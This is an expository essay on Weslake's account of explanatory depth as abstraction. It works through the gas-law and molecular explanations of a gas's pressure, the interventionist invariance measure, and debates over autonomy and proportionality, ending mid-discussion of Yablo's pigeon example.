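# Weslake's account of explanatory depth as abstraction across possible systems

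## The question of what makes an explanation deep

Philosophers of science use explanatory depth to rank explanations by their explanatory value. Newton's explanation of the tides is deep, while the explanation that salt dissolved because somebody put it in water is true but shallow. Both examples come from *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003), which holds that an explanation is deeper when its central generalization remains true under more changes. In *Explanatory Depth* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2010), Weslake argued that this measure is incomplete. Biology and thermodynamics sometimes seem to explain an event more deeply than fundamental physics does, and Weslake wanted an account of depth on which they really can.

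### One gas, two explanations

Weslake's main example is a gas in a cylinder, which he took from James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. The cylinder holds a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, behind a movable piston at temperature T and pressure P. When someone pulls the piston back, the gas spreads into the larger volume while a heat source holds the temperature at T, and the pressure settles at a new value, P′. The explanation has to show why the pressure settles at P′ rather than at some other value.

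One way to answer is to track every molecule. We would record each one's position and momentum just before the piston moves, then apply the laws of collision to work out where it goes, what it hits and how fast it leaves. Adding up the energy and momentum that all the molecules deliver to the walls would give P′. Nobody has done this or will, but we can suppose that somebody could.

The other way is to use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where n is the number of moles and R is a constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Suppose the gas starts at 300 kelvin in 25 litres (0.025 cubic metres). Then nRT is about 2,494 joules, and dividing by the volume gives a pressure of about 99,800 pascals, close to ordinary air pressure. When the piston doubles the volume to 50 litres, nRT stays the same, so the pressure halves to P′, about 49,900 pascals. This calculation is the whole explanation, and it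 also covers cases that never happened. At 75 litres the pressure would have been about 33,300 pascals, and at 50 litres with the heater set to 360 kelvin, about 59,900.

In his own version, Woodward adds that almost all the arrangements of molecules compatible with the starting temperature, pressure and volume would have ended at the same P′. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, which means they take up no volume in the space of possible arrangements. Weslake compresses all this into the gas law, which does no harm for most purposes.

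Many people think the gas law gives the better explanation, and not only because it is shorter. The molecular story includes many facts that made no difference to the pressure. If one molecule had started a little to the left, its collisions and soon those of all the others would have gone differently, but P′ would still have been 49,900 pascals. Woodward (2003) objected that someone who has only the molecular story has not learned under what conditions the pressure would have been different, which is what we wanted to know. Weslake thinks this objection is mistaken, although he shares the preference behind it. The preference extends beyond gases. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, notes that many of the best explanations of events in a physical world mention only things like a criminal's anger, natural selection or a rise in interest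 rates.

An obvious reply is that people prefer the gas law because they cannot track 6 × 10²³ molecules, and it would be odd if this human limitation told us anything about which explanation is deeper. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, observes that virtually everyone agrees our limits give us practical reasons to use higher-level explanations. The dispute is about whether someone with a complete fundamental physics and a calculator of unlimited memory and speed would still have any reason to prefer PV = nRT.

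Some philosophers favour lower-level explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* attributes three reasons for this preference to Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology. First, adding lower-level detail never spoils an explanation; at worst, the explanation explains too much. Second, the lower-level parts are what actually produce the outcome. Third, physics is causally complete, meaning that every physical event has a full set of physical causes, whereas how illuminating someone finds an explanation is partly subjective.

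The point about excess detail is the weakest of these, since whether irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse is what is in dispute. The encyclopedia entry raises a related difficulty, using the example of smoking and lung cancer. Each of the carcinogens in tobacco smoke makes a difference to only some cases, while smoking makes a difference to most, and doctors who want to reduce lung cancer tell people to stop smoking. This is a good reply for a disease across a population, but it is less clear that it applies to a single cylinder at a particular time, where the molecules present did produce the pressure.

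In 2018, Woodward took an intermediate position. He claims that if we had both explanations, the gas law would be no worse than the molecular one, though not that it would be better. He argues that once the temperature and volume are fixed, nearly all the remaining variation among the molecules is irrelevant to the pressure. Weslake wants a respect in which the gas law is the better explanation, even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation.

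### Explanation, intervention and invariance

To say what winning would amount to, one needs some vocabulary, and most of it comes from the interventionist account of explanation, which Woodward developed and on which he and Hitchcock built their measure of depth. What one wants to explain is the explanandum (here, that the new pressure is 49,900 pascals). What does the explaining is the explanans. Hitchcock and Woodward give every explanation the same form:

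X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ
Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)
Therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The capital letters stand for variables, and the small letters stand for the values they actually had. Weslake calls the first line the particular component of the explanation and the second line the general component. For the gas, the particular component is that n is one mole, T is 300 kelvin and V is 50 litres, and the general component is P = nRT/V. For the molecular explanation, the particular component is an enormous list of positions and momenta, and the general component is the laws of mechanics. Much of Weslake's argument depends on distinguishing these two components.

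The general component need not be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward use a rough formula on which a plant's height depends on the water and fertilizer it gets, plus some unknown error. The formula surely fails for some plants, but it can still explain the height of a particular plant, provided it correctly describes what would happen to that plant under at least some interventions.

An intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. Giving the plant more water from a can is an intervention on the amount of water. Blasting it with a high-pressure hose is not, because the jet also damages the plant, which affects its height regardless of how much water it receives. Researchers use controlled experiments to approximate interventions.

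A w-question, short for "what if things had been different", is about what the outcome would have been if some variable had taken another value. For example, if a formula assigns two centimetres of a plant's height to each litre of water, the plant would be six centimetres taller with three more litres. On the interventionist account, an explanation has to provide answers to some w-questions, and at least some of those answers have to differ from what actually happened. Doubling both the temperature and the volume of a gas leaves its pressure unchanged, so a generalization that was correct only about that case would not show what the pressure depends on. The requirement also rules out irrelevant factors. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without them either, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

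Invariance is the degree to which a generalization continues to hold when the system changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Hooke's law, which says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The law holds over a range of stretches, but it no longer describes the spring once a hard enough pull breaks it. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, though it also fails where the effects of general relativity become large.

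Hitchcock and Woodward argued that, above a minimum, generalizations vary continuously in how invariant they are, and that more invariant ones give deeper explanations, chiefly because they can be used to answer more w-questions about what the outcome depends on. The van der Waals equation, for example, refines the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, by allowing for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. It holds under a wider range of interventions, and so it explains more. This verdict seems right, but Weslake objects that, on this account, no explanation could be deeper than one from fundamental physics, because no generalization is more invariant than the fundamental laws.

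### Autonomy and fundamentalism

Weslake calls all the sciences apart from fundamental physics "nonfundamental", including chemistry, economics and thermodynamics. He defines autonomy as the view that there is at least one dimension of explanatory depth along which these sciences give deeper explanations than fundamental physics, and that in some contexts this dimension is the one that counts. Fundamentalism is the view that there is no such dimension.

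Autonomy is a weaker claim than its name suggests, because it is compatible with physics explaining every event. Weslake attributes the stronger view, that there are events physics cannot explain, to Hilary Putnam and, on quite different grounds, to Robert Batterman, but he does not need it. He can accept that the molecular explanation of the pressure is a good one. Autonomy also allows depth to have several dimensions, with the higher-level sciences ahead on only some of them. The molecular explanation can be deeper in one respect and the gas law deeper in another, and which respect matters may depend on why someone is asking.

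A fundamentalist can agree that the gas law explains the pressure and can go on using it. They claim only that the law never explains the pressure more deeply than fundamental physics does. Philosophers often use fundamentalism as a premise to argue that higher-level explanations are dispensable or not really explanations, but those conclusions go beyond fundamentalism itself.

To defend autonomy, Weslake has to find only one dimension on which the gas law is better, while the fundamentalist has to rule out every candidate. But the dimension has to be one of explanatory value, which makes Weslake's task a little harder. A fundamentalist can accept that the gas law is easier to write down, for example, because that doesn't make it a better explanation.

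Weslake begins by assuming autonomy, which he thinks is attractive in itself and fits naturally with how the sciences work. He treats it as a result that a good account of depth should deliver. Someone who believes that only ignorance makes the gas law look deeper can therefore agree that the interventionist measure leads to fundamentalism without seeing anything wrong with it. To persuade that reader, Weslake needs an independent reason to count his new dimension as explanatory. He offers several later in the paper, mostly drawn from the kinds of explanation scientists already value.

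### Supervenience and multiple realization

Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level facts when the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts also differ. If one gas is at 300 kelvin and another, made of the same kind of molecule, is at 301, then the molecules in the two gases must be moving differently in some way. Fixing everything about the molecules therefore fixes the temperature, but fixing the temperature does not fix everything about the molecules.

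Multiple realization means that one higher-level state can correspond to many different lower-level states. For example, a gas at 300 kelvin stays at that temperature if every molecule reverses direction or if two identical molecules trade velocities. An enormous number of molecular arrangements count as one mole of gas at 300 kelvin in 50 litres.

Woodward warns that the irrelevance of molecular detail, in his sense, is a much stronger condition than multiple realization, though the two are easy to confuse. Many molecular arrangements share a temperature, but that does not guarantee that they all lead to the same pressure, P′, after the piston moves. If half of them had led to one pressure and half to another, the gas law would have been useless for explaining P′, even though temperature would have been just as multiply realized. Almost all of them do lead to the same pressure, but this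 is a contingent fact about gases, and thermodynamics depends on it.

Weslake thinks that higher-level explanations, from chemistry up to the social sciences, commonly supervene on lower-level ones and are multiply realizable by them. He therefore expects autonomy to be widespread and the gas to be an ordinary case of it.

### From Putnam to *Levels of Explanation*

Weslake argues that depth has a further dimension, which he calls abstraction. An explanation is more abstract when the whole of it, including both its particular and general components, applies to a wider range of logically possible systems. The laws of mechanics apply to more systems than the gas law does, but the molecular explanation also specifies how the molecules are initially arranged, so it applies only to a gas that starts in exactly that arrangement. The gas law explanation applies to any gas with the same temperature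 and volume that obeys the law, however its molecules are arranged, so it is deeper on this dimension.

Weslake traces the basic idea to Putnam, who in papers from 1967 to 1975 defended explanations that ignore what things are made of. For example, we can explain why a square peg will not go into a round hole without knowing anything about its atoms. Putnam went further than Weslake does, holding that for some explananda abstraction outweighs every other virtue in every context. In the same period, Jerry Fodor's 1974 paper "Special Sciences" defended the independence of the higher-level sciences. In 1998, however, Fodor wrote that he did not know why there is anything except physics, or even how to think about the question.

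By 2010 there were several rival accounts of the value of higher-level explanations. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who called fundamentalism "an extremely uncongenial doctrine", appealed to information that microscopic explanations leave out. Stephen Yablo appealed to proportionality, the requirement that a cited cause be exactly as specific as its effect requires. Michael Strevens, whose theory Weslake regards as the closest to his own, also valued the generality of whole explanations but tied it to a theory of which causes make a difference. Weslake's contribution was to defend abstraction separately from these larger theories, as an addition to the interventionist account.

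Franklin-Hall attacked the interventionists again in 2016, and Woodward answered both critics in a 2018 paper. *Autonomy generalised*, a later paper that builds on Woodward's answer, allows autonomy to be partial, so that some lower-level details matter to an outcome while others do not. Both papers use "autonomy" to mean that lower-level detail is irrelevant once the higher-level facts are given, which is not what Weslake means by it. A gas can be autonomous in their sense even if the gas law is no deeper than mechanics.

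Robertson and Wilson (2024), in their *Introduction* to the Oxford volume *Levels of Explanation*, report that it has gradually become orthodoxy that the best explanations need not be found at the fundamental level. They cite Weslake, along with Hitchcock and Woodward, for the rough idea that deeper explanations are those that generalize better. The orthodoxy is loose, because philosophers support it for different reasons. Robertson and Wilson list several, including that higher-level explanations are more proportionate, deeper, more abstract, or easier to compute with. The last reason is compatible with fundamentalism, since a fundamentalist could accept it and hold that we prefer the gas law only because we cannot follow 6 × 10²³ molecules.

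## Why range of invariance always favours fundamental physics

Weslake first looks for a measure of depth in an older theory of explanation, where the trouble with invariance appears in a simpler form. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means concerning laws). On this account, an explanation of an event is a sound deductive argument for it that needs at least one law of nature as a premise. The argument explains the event because anyone with good reason to believe the premises has equally good reason to expect the event.

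### Expecting the planets

Hempel and Oppenheim never worked out what makes one explanation deeper than another. Weslake uses the solar system to show that expectation alone cannot supply the answer. Suppose we want to explain why the planets are in a certain configuration, E. We start from P, a list of the planets' positions and momenta relative to the sun at some earlier time, and add one of three generalizations:

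- L1: Newton's laws of motion (here including his law of gravitation)
- L2: Kepler's laws of motion
- L3: Whenever P, then E

Any of these, together with P, lets us deduce E. If all three are true and equally well supported, they give us equally good reason to expect E. But Newton's laws seem to explain the configuration more deeply than Kepler's do, and L3 hardly seems to explain it at all. We could exclude L3 by denying that it is a law, but Newton's and Kepler's laws would still give us equally good reason to expect E.

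Weslake bases his remedy on a passing remark by Hempel in 1959 about the predictions that a law makes possible in other situations. L3 is useful only when the planets start from P. Kepler's laws cover any planet's orbit round the sun, so we can use them to calculate that a planet 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth takes about 11.9 years to complete an orbit. Newton's laws cover those orbits as well as cannonballs and tides. Weslake uses "scope" for the range of possible systems to which a generalization applies. If depth increases with scope, the three generalizations fall into the order we wanted. Because scope is a range of possible systems, a law does not gain scope when the universe happens to contain many instances of it.

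Hitchcock and Woodward had already considered this remedy and thought it out of place in Hempel's theory. If the point of an explanation is to give us reason to expect the event, a law of narrow scope that covers the event does that just as well as a law of wide scope. Anyone who adds scope to the theory therefore needs a separate reason to value scope.

Weslake's own objection is that the remedy leads to fundamentalism. Physicists want fundamental laws that cover every physically possible event, while chemists, biologists and economists want generalizations about only some of those events. If physicists succeed, their laws will have the widest scope, so their explanations will always be the deepest.

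### Six ways to be invariant

Hitchcock and Woodward's measure concerns changes to the system we are explaining, and ignores other systems. Take an object that falls for three seconds. In their canonical form, an explanation that uses Galileo's law of free fall looks like this:

h = 44.1 metres
t = √(h / 4.9)
Therefore t = 3 seconds

Here h is height in metres, t is time in seconds, and 4.9 is half the acceleration due to gravity near the Earth's surface. If someone had dropped the object from 78.4 metres, it would have fallen for four seconds, as Galileo's law predicts. A more invariant generalization would give a deeper explanation of the same fall.

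A generalization can be more invariant in several ways. Hitchcock and Woodward described seven, which Weslake reduces to six:

| Variety | A generalization has more of it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | it gives more accurate values within a given range | A better measurement of local gravity improves Galileo's predictions at every height. |
| Robustness | it holds under a wider range of interventions | Special relativity still holds at speeds close to that of light, where Newton's laws fail. |
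| Continuity | the range of interventions has fewer gaps | Galileo's law holds for all ordinary heights, while a doctored formula might be right only at 10, 20 and 30 metres. |
| Stability | the range has fewer gaps and includes the actual value | For a fall from 44.1 metres, a formula that holds from 40 to 50 metres does better than one that holds at 44.1 and then only above 60. |
| Insensitivity | it holds under more ways of carrying out an intervention | A formula for a plant's height that uses its water week by week can allow for someone pouring on most of the water on the last day, while one that uses the season's total cannot. |
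| Portability | it holds under a wider range of background conditions | Newton's laws give the right falling time on Mars, while Galileo's law does not. |

The word "stability" can cause confusion, because Woodward uses it for what this list calls portability.

Hitchcock and Woodward think a generalization with enough gaps in its range explains nothing. Their example is a doctored version of Galileo's law, h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at². At each of the chosen heights, h₀ to hₙ, one bracket is zero, so the added term vanishes and the formula agrees with Galileo's, but at other heights it is wrong. They compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day.

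Portability raises a puzzle, because every generalization holds under countless changes in the background. Galileo's law would survive any change in the price of tea in China, but this doesn't make it any more explanatory. Hitchcock and Woodward answer that a generalization that holds across changes in relevant background conditions usually does so because it includes some of those conditions as variables. If someone drops the object from 44.1 metres on Mars, it takes nearly five seconds to land, but Galileo's law still gives three. Newton's laws give the right answer because they include the planet's mass and radius.

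Population genetics offers a similar case. Biologists use the Hardy-Weinberg law to calculate how common each genotype will be in the next generation from how common each gene is in this one. The law holds only if, among other things, mating is random and there is no migration, mutation or natural selection. More complex equations include several of these factors, and so hold when the law fails. Hitchcock and Woodward regard adding factors in this way as perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, since it shows more of what the outcome depends on.

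The varieties can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward mention older institutional economics, which often described its subject accurately but explained little. Modern industrial organization theory explains more but leaves out details of particular firms and markets, so it describes them less accurately. Someone's preference between the two may depend on how much they care about accuracy, and Weslake agrees that the weight given to each variety can vary with context.

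### The argument from invariance to fundamentalism

The weights make no difference, though, if one set of generalizations comes first in every variety. Weslake's argument depends on this:

1. An explanation is deeper the more invariant its generalization is, and nothing else affects its depth.
2. The fundamental laws are maximally accurate, robust, continuous, stable, insensitive and portable.
3. So explanations that use the fundamental laws are always the deepest.
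4. But autonomy is true: other sciences sometimes give deeper explanations than fundamental physics.
5. So invariance is not all there is to depth.

Weslake supports the second premise with Woodward's own view that laws of nature are one kind of invariant generalization. On this view, it is natural to think of the fundamental laws as the ones that would hold under any physically possible change. Weslake notes that some theories of laws, most notably David Lewis's, do not have this consequence.

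Franklin-Hall also concluded that, by the 2003 measure, the explanations of the higher-level sciences are "uniformly impoverished", because they mention fewer of the features on which the outcome depends. Woodward replied that this is an exaggeration, partly because interventionists mean to compare only explanations that somebody can actually produce. Nobody can derive the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics, so economists do not have to choose between that derivation and their own theories. This is a fair account of how scientists use the measure. But Weslake wants to know which explanation would be deeper if we had both, and Woodward's reply does not address that question.

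### Are the fundamental laws really maximal?

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of physics, denies that the fundamental laws have the widest reach. Hitchcock and Woodward summarize her case from *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). She distinguishes fundamental laws, such as Schrödinger's equation, from phenomenological laws, such as those describing how fast unstable isotopes decay. Physicists formulate phenomenological laws mainly from direct experimental evidence. When they try to derive one from a fundamental law, they ignore all but a few of the factors at work, drop small terms from infinite series and replace equations they cannot solve with ones they can. The result often describes the actual system less accurately than the phenomenological law does.

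If this is right, fundamental physics is not always the most accurate, and someone who cared most about accuracy might sometimes prefer the phenomenological law. If the inaccuracy comes only from the shortcuts, it does little damage to the argument, because Weslake is comparing ideally complete explanations, and a physicist with unlimited powers of calculation would not need shortcuts. But if the fundamental laws themselves fail in some ordinary situations, the second premise is false.

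Weslake assumes that fundamental physics has wide reach, which he calls a very plausible empirical assumption, and he refers to other philosophers for the debate. The assumption matters little to his argument, since Cartwright's view would remove one obstacle to autonomy. But her view would also remove part of the reason for looking beyond invariance, because a higher-level generalization might then be more invariant than a fundamental one.

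A different worry is that the comparison itself is unclear. Marcellesi (2012), in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, asks what it means for a generalization to hold under a "wider range" of interventions. It cannot mean a larger number of interventions. A driver can move a gear stick into third gear with infinitely many slightly different hand movements, so even a modest generalization about gear sticks holds under infinitely many interventions. Marcellesi also considers whether "wider" could mean more important or more varied interventions, and argues that both readings sometimes favour an explanation whose cause fits the effect less well.

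We can compare two ranges without counting by asking whether one contains the other. There are infinitely many even numbers and whole numbers, but the whole numbers include all the even ones and the odd ones too. Similarly, one generalization is more invariant than another if it holds under every intervention the other does and some further ones.

This test does not settle every case. One formula for a plant's height might hold only when someone reduces the water, and another only when someone increases it, so neither range contains the other. Woodward accepted in his 2003 book that comparing ranges gives only a partial ordering. *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (Imbert 2013) quotes this passage in criticizing him. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest some ways to choose when ranges merely overlap, such as preferring the generalization whose range has the actual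 value more squarely inside it.

Gaps in the ordering do not help autonomy much. If the ranges of the gas law and the laws of mechanics are not comparable, then neither the gas law explanation nor the molecular explanation is deeper than the other. Weslake thinks that the range of the laws of mechanics does contain that of the gas law, because the gas law holds only under some of the molecular conditions that the laws of mechanics cover. He needs supervenience to say so. Temperature is not a variable in the molecular explanation, so the two ranges are comparable only because every change in temperature is also some change in the molecules.

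Reading "wider" as "more important" would not make the gas law deeper than the fundamental laws. Someone might care only about moving pistons and adjusting heaters, but the fundamental laws also hold under those interventions, so the gas law could at most be equally deep.

### Keeping the measure and rejecting autonomy

A fundamentalist can accept the first three steps of the argument without accepting the fourth, which Weslake assumes without argument. The argument so far doesn't settle whether we should give up autonomy or the claim that explanatory depth depends only on invariance.

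Woodward doubts that intuition can settle whether an economic explanation of financial markets would be better than one from particle physics if we had both. He has no strong intuition about this himself and sees no reason to trust people who do. Scientists have never had to make such a choice, so their practice offers no guide. He also thinks the argument proves too much. Scientists prefer theories that predict better or have fewer adjustable parameters. If a complete fundamental physics would beat every other science on these points, the same reasoning would require us to reject prediction and economy as standards for judging theories, which would be absurd.

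The point about intuitions seems to me harder for Weslake to answer than the one about proving too much.

Weslake wants to add to invariance rather than discard it, just as we would not discard prediction on learning that physics predicts best. But a reader without an intuition in favour of the gas law has, so far, no reason to think that anything is missing.

Weslake explains in a note that he is criticizing only the idea that Hitchcock and Woodward's account covers every dimension of depth. He adds that they do not claim this and that Woodward (2003) explicitly denies it. Weslake also says that his own view is fully compatible with the interventionist account of explanation. So no one in the debate holds the first premise as it stands.

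Hitchcock and Woodward do allow for another kind of depth. If we have explained a plant's height by the water it received, we can improve the explanation by adding why it received that much water, perhaps because of the weather, or how the water affected its growth. They credit these additions to Lewis and accept them as a separate way of improving an explanation. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) similarly grants that explanatory power may have further dimensions, though it adopts the w-question measure because it is clear and widely held.

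Adding more of the causal history will not establish autonomy, however, because a complete molecular explanation could include all of it. So if the gas law explanation is deeper in some respect, that respect cannot be any of the six varieties of invariance or a fuller account of the causes.

### Imbert's complaint about irrelevant facts

Imbert also criticises this measure, though without mentioning autonomy. He objects that explanations score higher on it for including irrelevant facts. He considers Kepler's second law, according to which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In early January, the Earth is about 147.1 million kilometres from the sun and moves at about 30.3 kilometres per second. In early July, it is about 152.1 million kilometres away and moves at about 29.3 kilometres per second. At both times, the line sweeps out roughly 2.2 billion square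 kilometres every second.

One explanation uses angular momentum. For a planet of mass m, at position r from the sun and with velocity v, the angular momentum is L = m(r × v), and Newton's second law gives its rate of change:

dL/dt = r × F

The right-hand side is the torque, the turning effect of the force F. Gravity pulls the planet straight towards the sun, so the torque is zero and L stays constant. The line sweeps out area at a rate equal to the size of L divided by 2m, so that rate stays constant too.

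The other explanation comes from Newton's *Principia*, which divides the orbit into short, equal steps of time. In one step, the planet moves from A to B, with the sun at S. With no force acting on it, it would move the same distance in the same direction in the next step, reaching a point c. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal areas, because their bases AB and Bc are equal and lie on one line, and they share the corner S. But at B the sun pulls the planet towards S, which shifts its endpoint parallel to the line SB, from c to another point, C. Since C is as far from that line as c is, the triangles SBc and SBC have the same height on the shared base SB, and so the same area.

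The law of areas depends on the direction of the force, not its strength, so it would still hold if gravity were twice as strong or if a force produced more acceleration than Newton's second law allows. The angular momentum explanation still includes the exact relation between force and acceleration, which makes no difference to whether the areas are equal.

Range of invariance cannot rank these two explanations, because neither range contains the other. We can use the angular momentum equation to calculate how the rate at which the planet sweeps out area would change if a sideways force acted on it or if more bodies joined the system. Newton's triangles show that the equal-areas law would survive a change in the second law. Imbert thinks the triangles give the better explanation, since they leave out what is irrelevant to the equal areas. On his account, the angular momentum explanation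 gets credit for information that would help to explain different motions.

Imbert proposes that an explanation is deeper when its premises, and therefore the explanandum, hold in a wider range of circumstances. He calls this range the domain of strict invariance. It measures how well an explanation answers "would-still" questions, such as whether the areas would still be equal if gravity were stronger. Hitchcock and Woodward are more interested in what would have made the outcome different. Imbert thinks the two aims conflict, because we need detailed premises to calculate many different outcomes and sparse ones to cover many circumstances with the same outcome. He also recognizes that his criterion is not enough on its own, since it would make every fact its own best explanation.

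An interventionist could reply that the extra information is relevant. The areas are equal because there is no sideways force, and someone who can calculate the effect of such a force knows more about what the law of areas depends on. Imbert would answer that knowing the force points at the sun is enough to explain the equal areas. They disagree about whether explaining why something happened includes explaining what would have happened if conditions had been different.

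Imbert leaves room for both kinds of explanation. An optical fibre designer wants a formula for controlling light in many conditions, even if some of the formula is irrelevant to any particular fibre. Someone hoping to see a green flash, a spot of green light that sometimes appears above the sun at sunset, wants to know every condition that leaves the flash unaffected.

His example helps Weslake somewhat against the fundamentalist. Strict invariance, like abstraction, is a property of a whole explanation and not of its generalization alone. Since both explanations of the law of areas come from classical mechanics, a reader can prefer Newton's explanation using triangles without already believing that the higher-level sciences sometimes explain things more deeply than physics does.

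## Whether higher-level explanations contain information that lower-level ones lack

If the gas law is no more invariant than the laws of mechanics, its advantage may be the information it gives us. According to Weslake, this is the most common way to defend autonomy. Its defenders hold that the higher-level explanation contains information that the lower-level one lacks, however long and exact the lower-level one is. Weslake thinks they are wrong. If they were right, there would be much less need for a new dimension of depth.

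### What seems to be missing

Suppose we have worked out the gas's new pressure molecule by molecule, and someone asks what it would have been with the heater at 360 kelvin. We can answer in one line with the gas law, but not from our calculation, which covered only one arrangement of molecules at 300 kelvin. Woodward (2003) accepted that we can use the molecular explanation to answer many w-questions, such as what would have happened if one molecule had started elsewhere, but he objected that we had asked a different one.

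Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concluded in a 1992 paper that a higher-level explanation contains extra information of the form "if the actual microscopic history had not occurred, the outcome would still have occurred". In one of their examples, someone heats water in a sealed glass until the glass cracks. We could explain the crack by saying that a certain fast molecule struck the glass, or by saying that the water was boiling. If that molecule had missed, another would soon have cracked the glass. We can learn this from the fact that the water was boiling, but not from the path of the one molecule.

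Not every fact of this form helps to explain the outcome. Suppose somebody was standing by with a hammer, ready to break the glass if the heat failed to. The glass would still have broken without the actual molecular history, but the hammer does not explain the crack. To exclude such cases, Jackson and Pettit used David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its actual causal history, which here includes the boiling but not the hammer. Weslake replies that this concedes the point, because a complete molecular explanation describes the whole actual history and so already implicitly contains anything that depends only on that history.

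### Weslake's dilemma

Weslake generalizes this reply by dividing the supposedly missing information into two kinds. Modal information is about what would have happened if things had been different. Taxonomic information is about how we describe and classify things, such as which arrangements of molecules count as a gas at 300 kelvin. He argues that the fundamental explanation contains the modal information and that taxonomic information does not explain anything.

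The argument about modal information has three steps:

1. The fundamental explanation includes the fundamental laws. For any exact change in the positions and momenta of the molecules, these laws fix the outcome or, if they are indeterministic, the probability of each outcome.
2. If a reasonable form of physicalism is true, every question about temperature, volume or any other higher-level variable corresponds to a question about the molecules.
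3. So we can use the fundamental explanation to answer any question about what would have happened in a physically possible case.

Weslake also points out that Woodward got the information in the gas explanation by applying the laws of collision to the whole range of possible starting arrangements. Anyone who has those laws therefore has the source of everything the gas law adds.

Someone who thinks microscopic explanations lack information that higher-level ones contain could reply that a microscopic explanation should contain no laws. It would record only that this molecule hit that one, which then hit the wall, and so on. Weslake calls this a singular explanation, and he agrees that it lacks modal information. But physicists use laws in their explanations. The gas law might be deeper than the singular explanation without being deeper than the microscopic explanation that includes laws,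 and the comparison with the explanation that includes laws is the one that matters for autonomy.

The idea that the missing information is taxonomic comes from another passage in Woodward (2003), which suggests that the molecular explanation leaves out how the microscopic and macroscopic variables are related. Weslake finds this puzzling, because Woodward's own molecular explanation ends by adding up the energy and momentum delivered to the walls to get the pressure. If it stopped at the list of trajectories and never mentioned pressure, it would not answer the question, which was about pressure. With a definition of pressure in molecular terms added, it would answer the question and be as deep as the gas law explanation.

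He gives the same answer to people who say that higher-level sciences capture patterns that physics misses, or that their explanations are simpler or easier to understand. Unless these claims are about what would have happened in other conditions, he regards them as irrelevant to explanation. This part of the dilemma depends on the interventionist account more than the rest does. Philip Kitcher, for example, thinks we explain by reducing the number of types of fact we have to accept as brute. On his view, information about patterns could be explanatory even if it answered no w-question.

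### Does physics settle what would have happened?

The physicalist premise is stronger than it looks. Supervenience allows the same change in temperature to correspond to many different changes in the molecules. The question "What if the temperature had been 360 kelvin?" therefore corresponds to an enormous number of exact questions, one for each arrangement of molecules at that temperature. The laws of mechanics fix an answer to each. In almost all of these arrangements the pressure would be 59,900 pascals, but in a few highly unusual ones it would be different.

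To get a single answer from these many, we have to ignore the freakish arrangements or say which arrangement the heater would have produced. The laws of collision alone do not justify either, since the freakish arrangements obey them too. A physicalist could add the exact state of the heater and its surroundings, or an assumption about how probable the different arrangements are. Either seems reasonable to include in a complete physical explanation. The gas law has no advantage here, because anyone who relies on it simply ignores the exceptions.

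Weslake acknowledges in a note that one could defend autonomy by rejecting the premise. He reports that Barry Loewer, a philosopher of physics, reads Jerry Fodor as doing so. On this kind of view, for example, the laws of economics are facts in their own right, and the fundamental laws do not settle what a market would have done if interest rates had risen.

But given supervenience, any rise in interest rates is also some rearrangement of particles, and the laws of physics already fix what follows from each exact rearrangement, or at least the odds of each outcome. An independent economic law would then have to agree with the laws of physics or conflict with them. If it agrees, it is hard to see what it adds. Its best chance of adding something is to help determine which of the many possible rearrangements would have occurred, a narrower role than people who think lower-level explanations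 lack information usually have in mind.

### From settling an answer to providing one

Even if fundamental physics determines every answer, an explanation from fundamental physics may not provide those answers. Woodward stresses this distinction in his 2018 paper. He holds that an explanation answers a w-question only if it shows how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, so that someone could read off the dependence. In physics, this usually means writing down the equations and presenting a solution.

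His example is Richard Feynman's remark in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, that is, why some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Feynman had helped to create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that governs the electrons involved. If an explanation only had to be implicit in the theory, he would already have had one. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for explaining superconductivity.

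Woodward compares this to the difference between knowing that a mathematical claim has a proof and writing the proof down. He insists that this difference is objective, even though our abilities affect which proofs we manage to write.

This seems right about Feynman, but Weslake is comparing two fully written-out explanations, and both require us to calculate the answer from what they contain. To find the pressure at 75 litres with the formula P = nRT/V, we have to do a division. With the molecular explanation, we have to choose an arrangement that fills 75 litres and work through its collisions. A calculator of unlimited speed could easily do either calculation.

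Another difference is that temperature is a variable in the gas law but not in the molecular explanation. But we could add a molecular definition of temperature to that explanation, just as we could with pressure. So the distinction between settling an answer and providing it does not give the gas law an advantage when both explanations are available.

### The pigeon and the scarlet card

In a 1992 paper, Stephen Yablo tried to say more precisely what is wrong with too much detail, using his idea of proportionality. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at cards of any shade of red and at no others, and the pigeon pecks at a scarlet card. We could say it pecked because the card was scarlet or because the card was red. Both seem true, but most people think the redness explains the pecking better.

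Yablo's definition uses two technical words. Scarlet is a determinate of red, which means that it is one specific way of being red, and red is a determinable of scarlet. As Woodward states the definition, a property C is proportional to an effect E if and only if:

- for any determinable C* of C, if C* had been present without C, then E would not have occurred; and
- for any determinate C′ of C, if C had been present without C′, then E would still have occurred.

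Red meets both conditions. The pigeon would not have pecked if the card had been another colour, but it would still have pecked if the card had been a different shade of red. Scarlet is therefore too specific, and being coloured is not specific enough.

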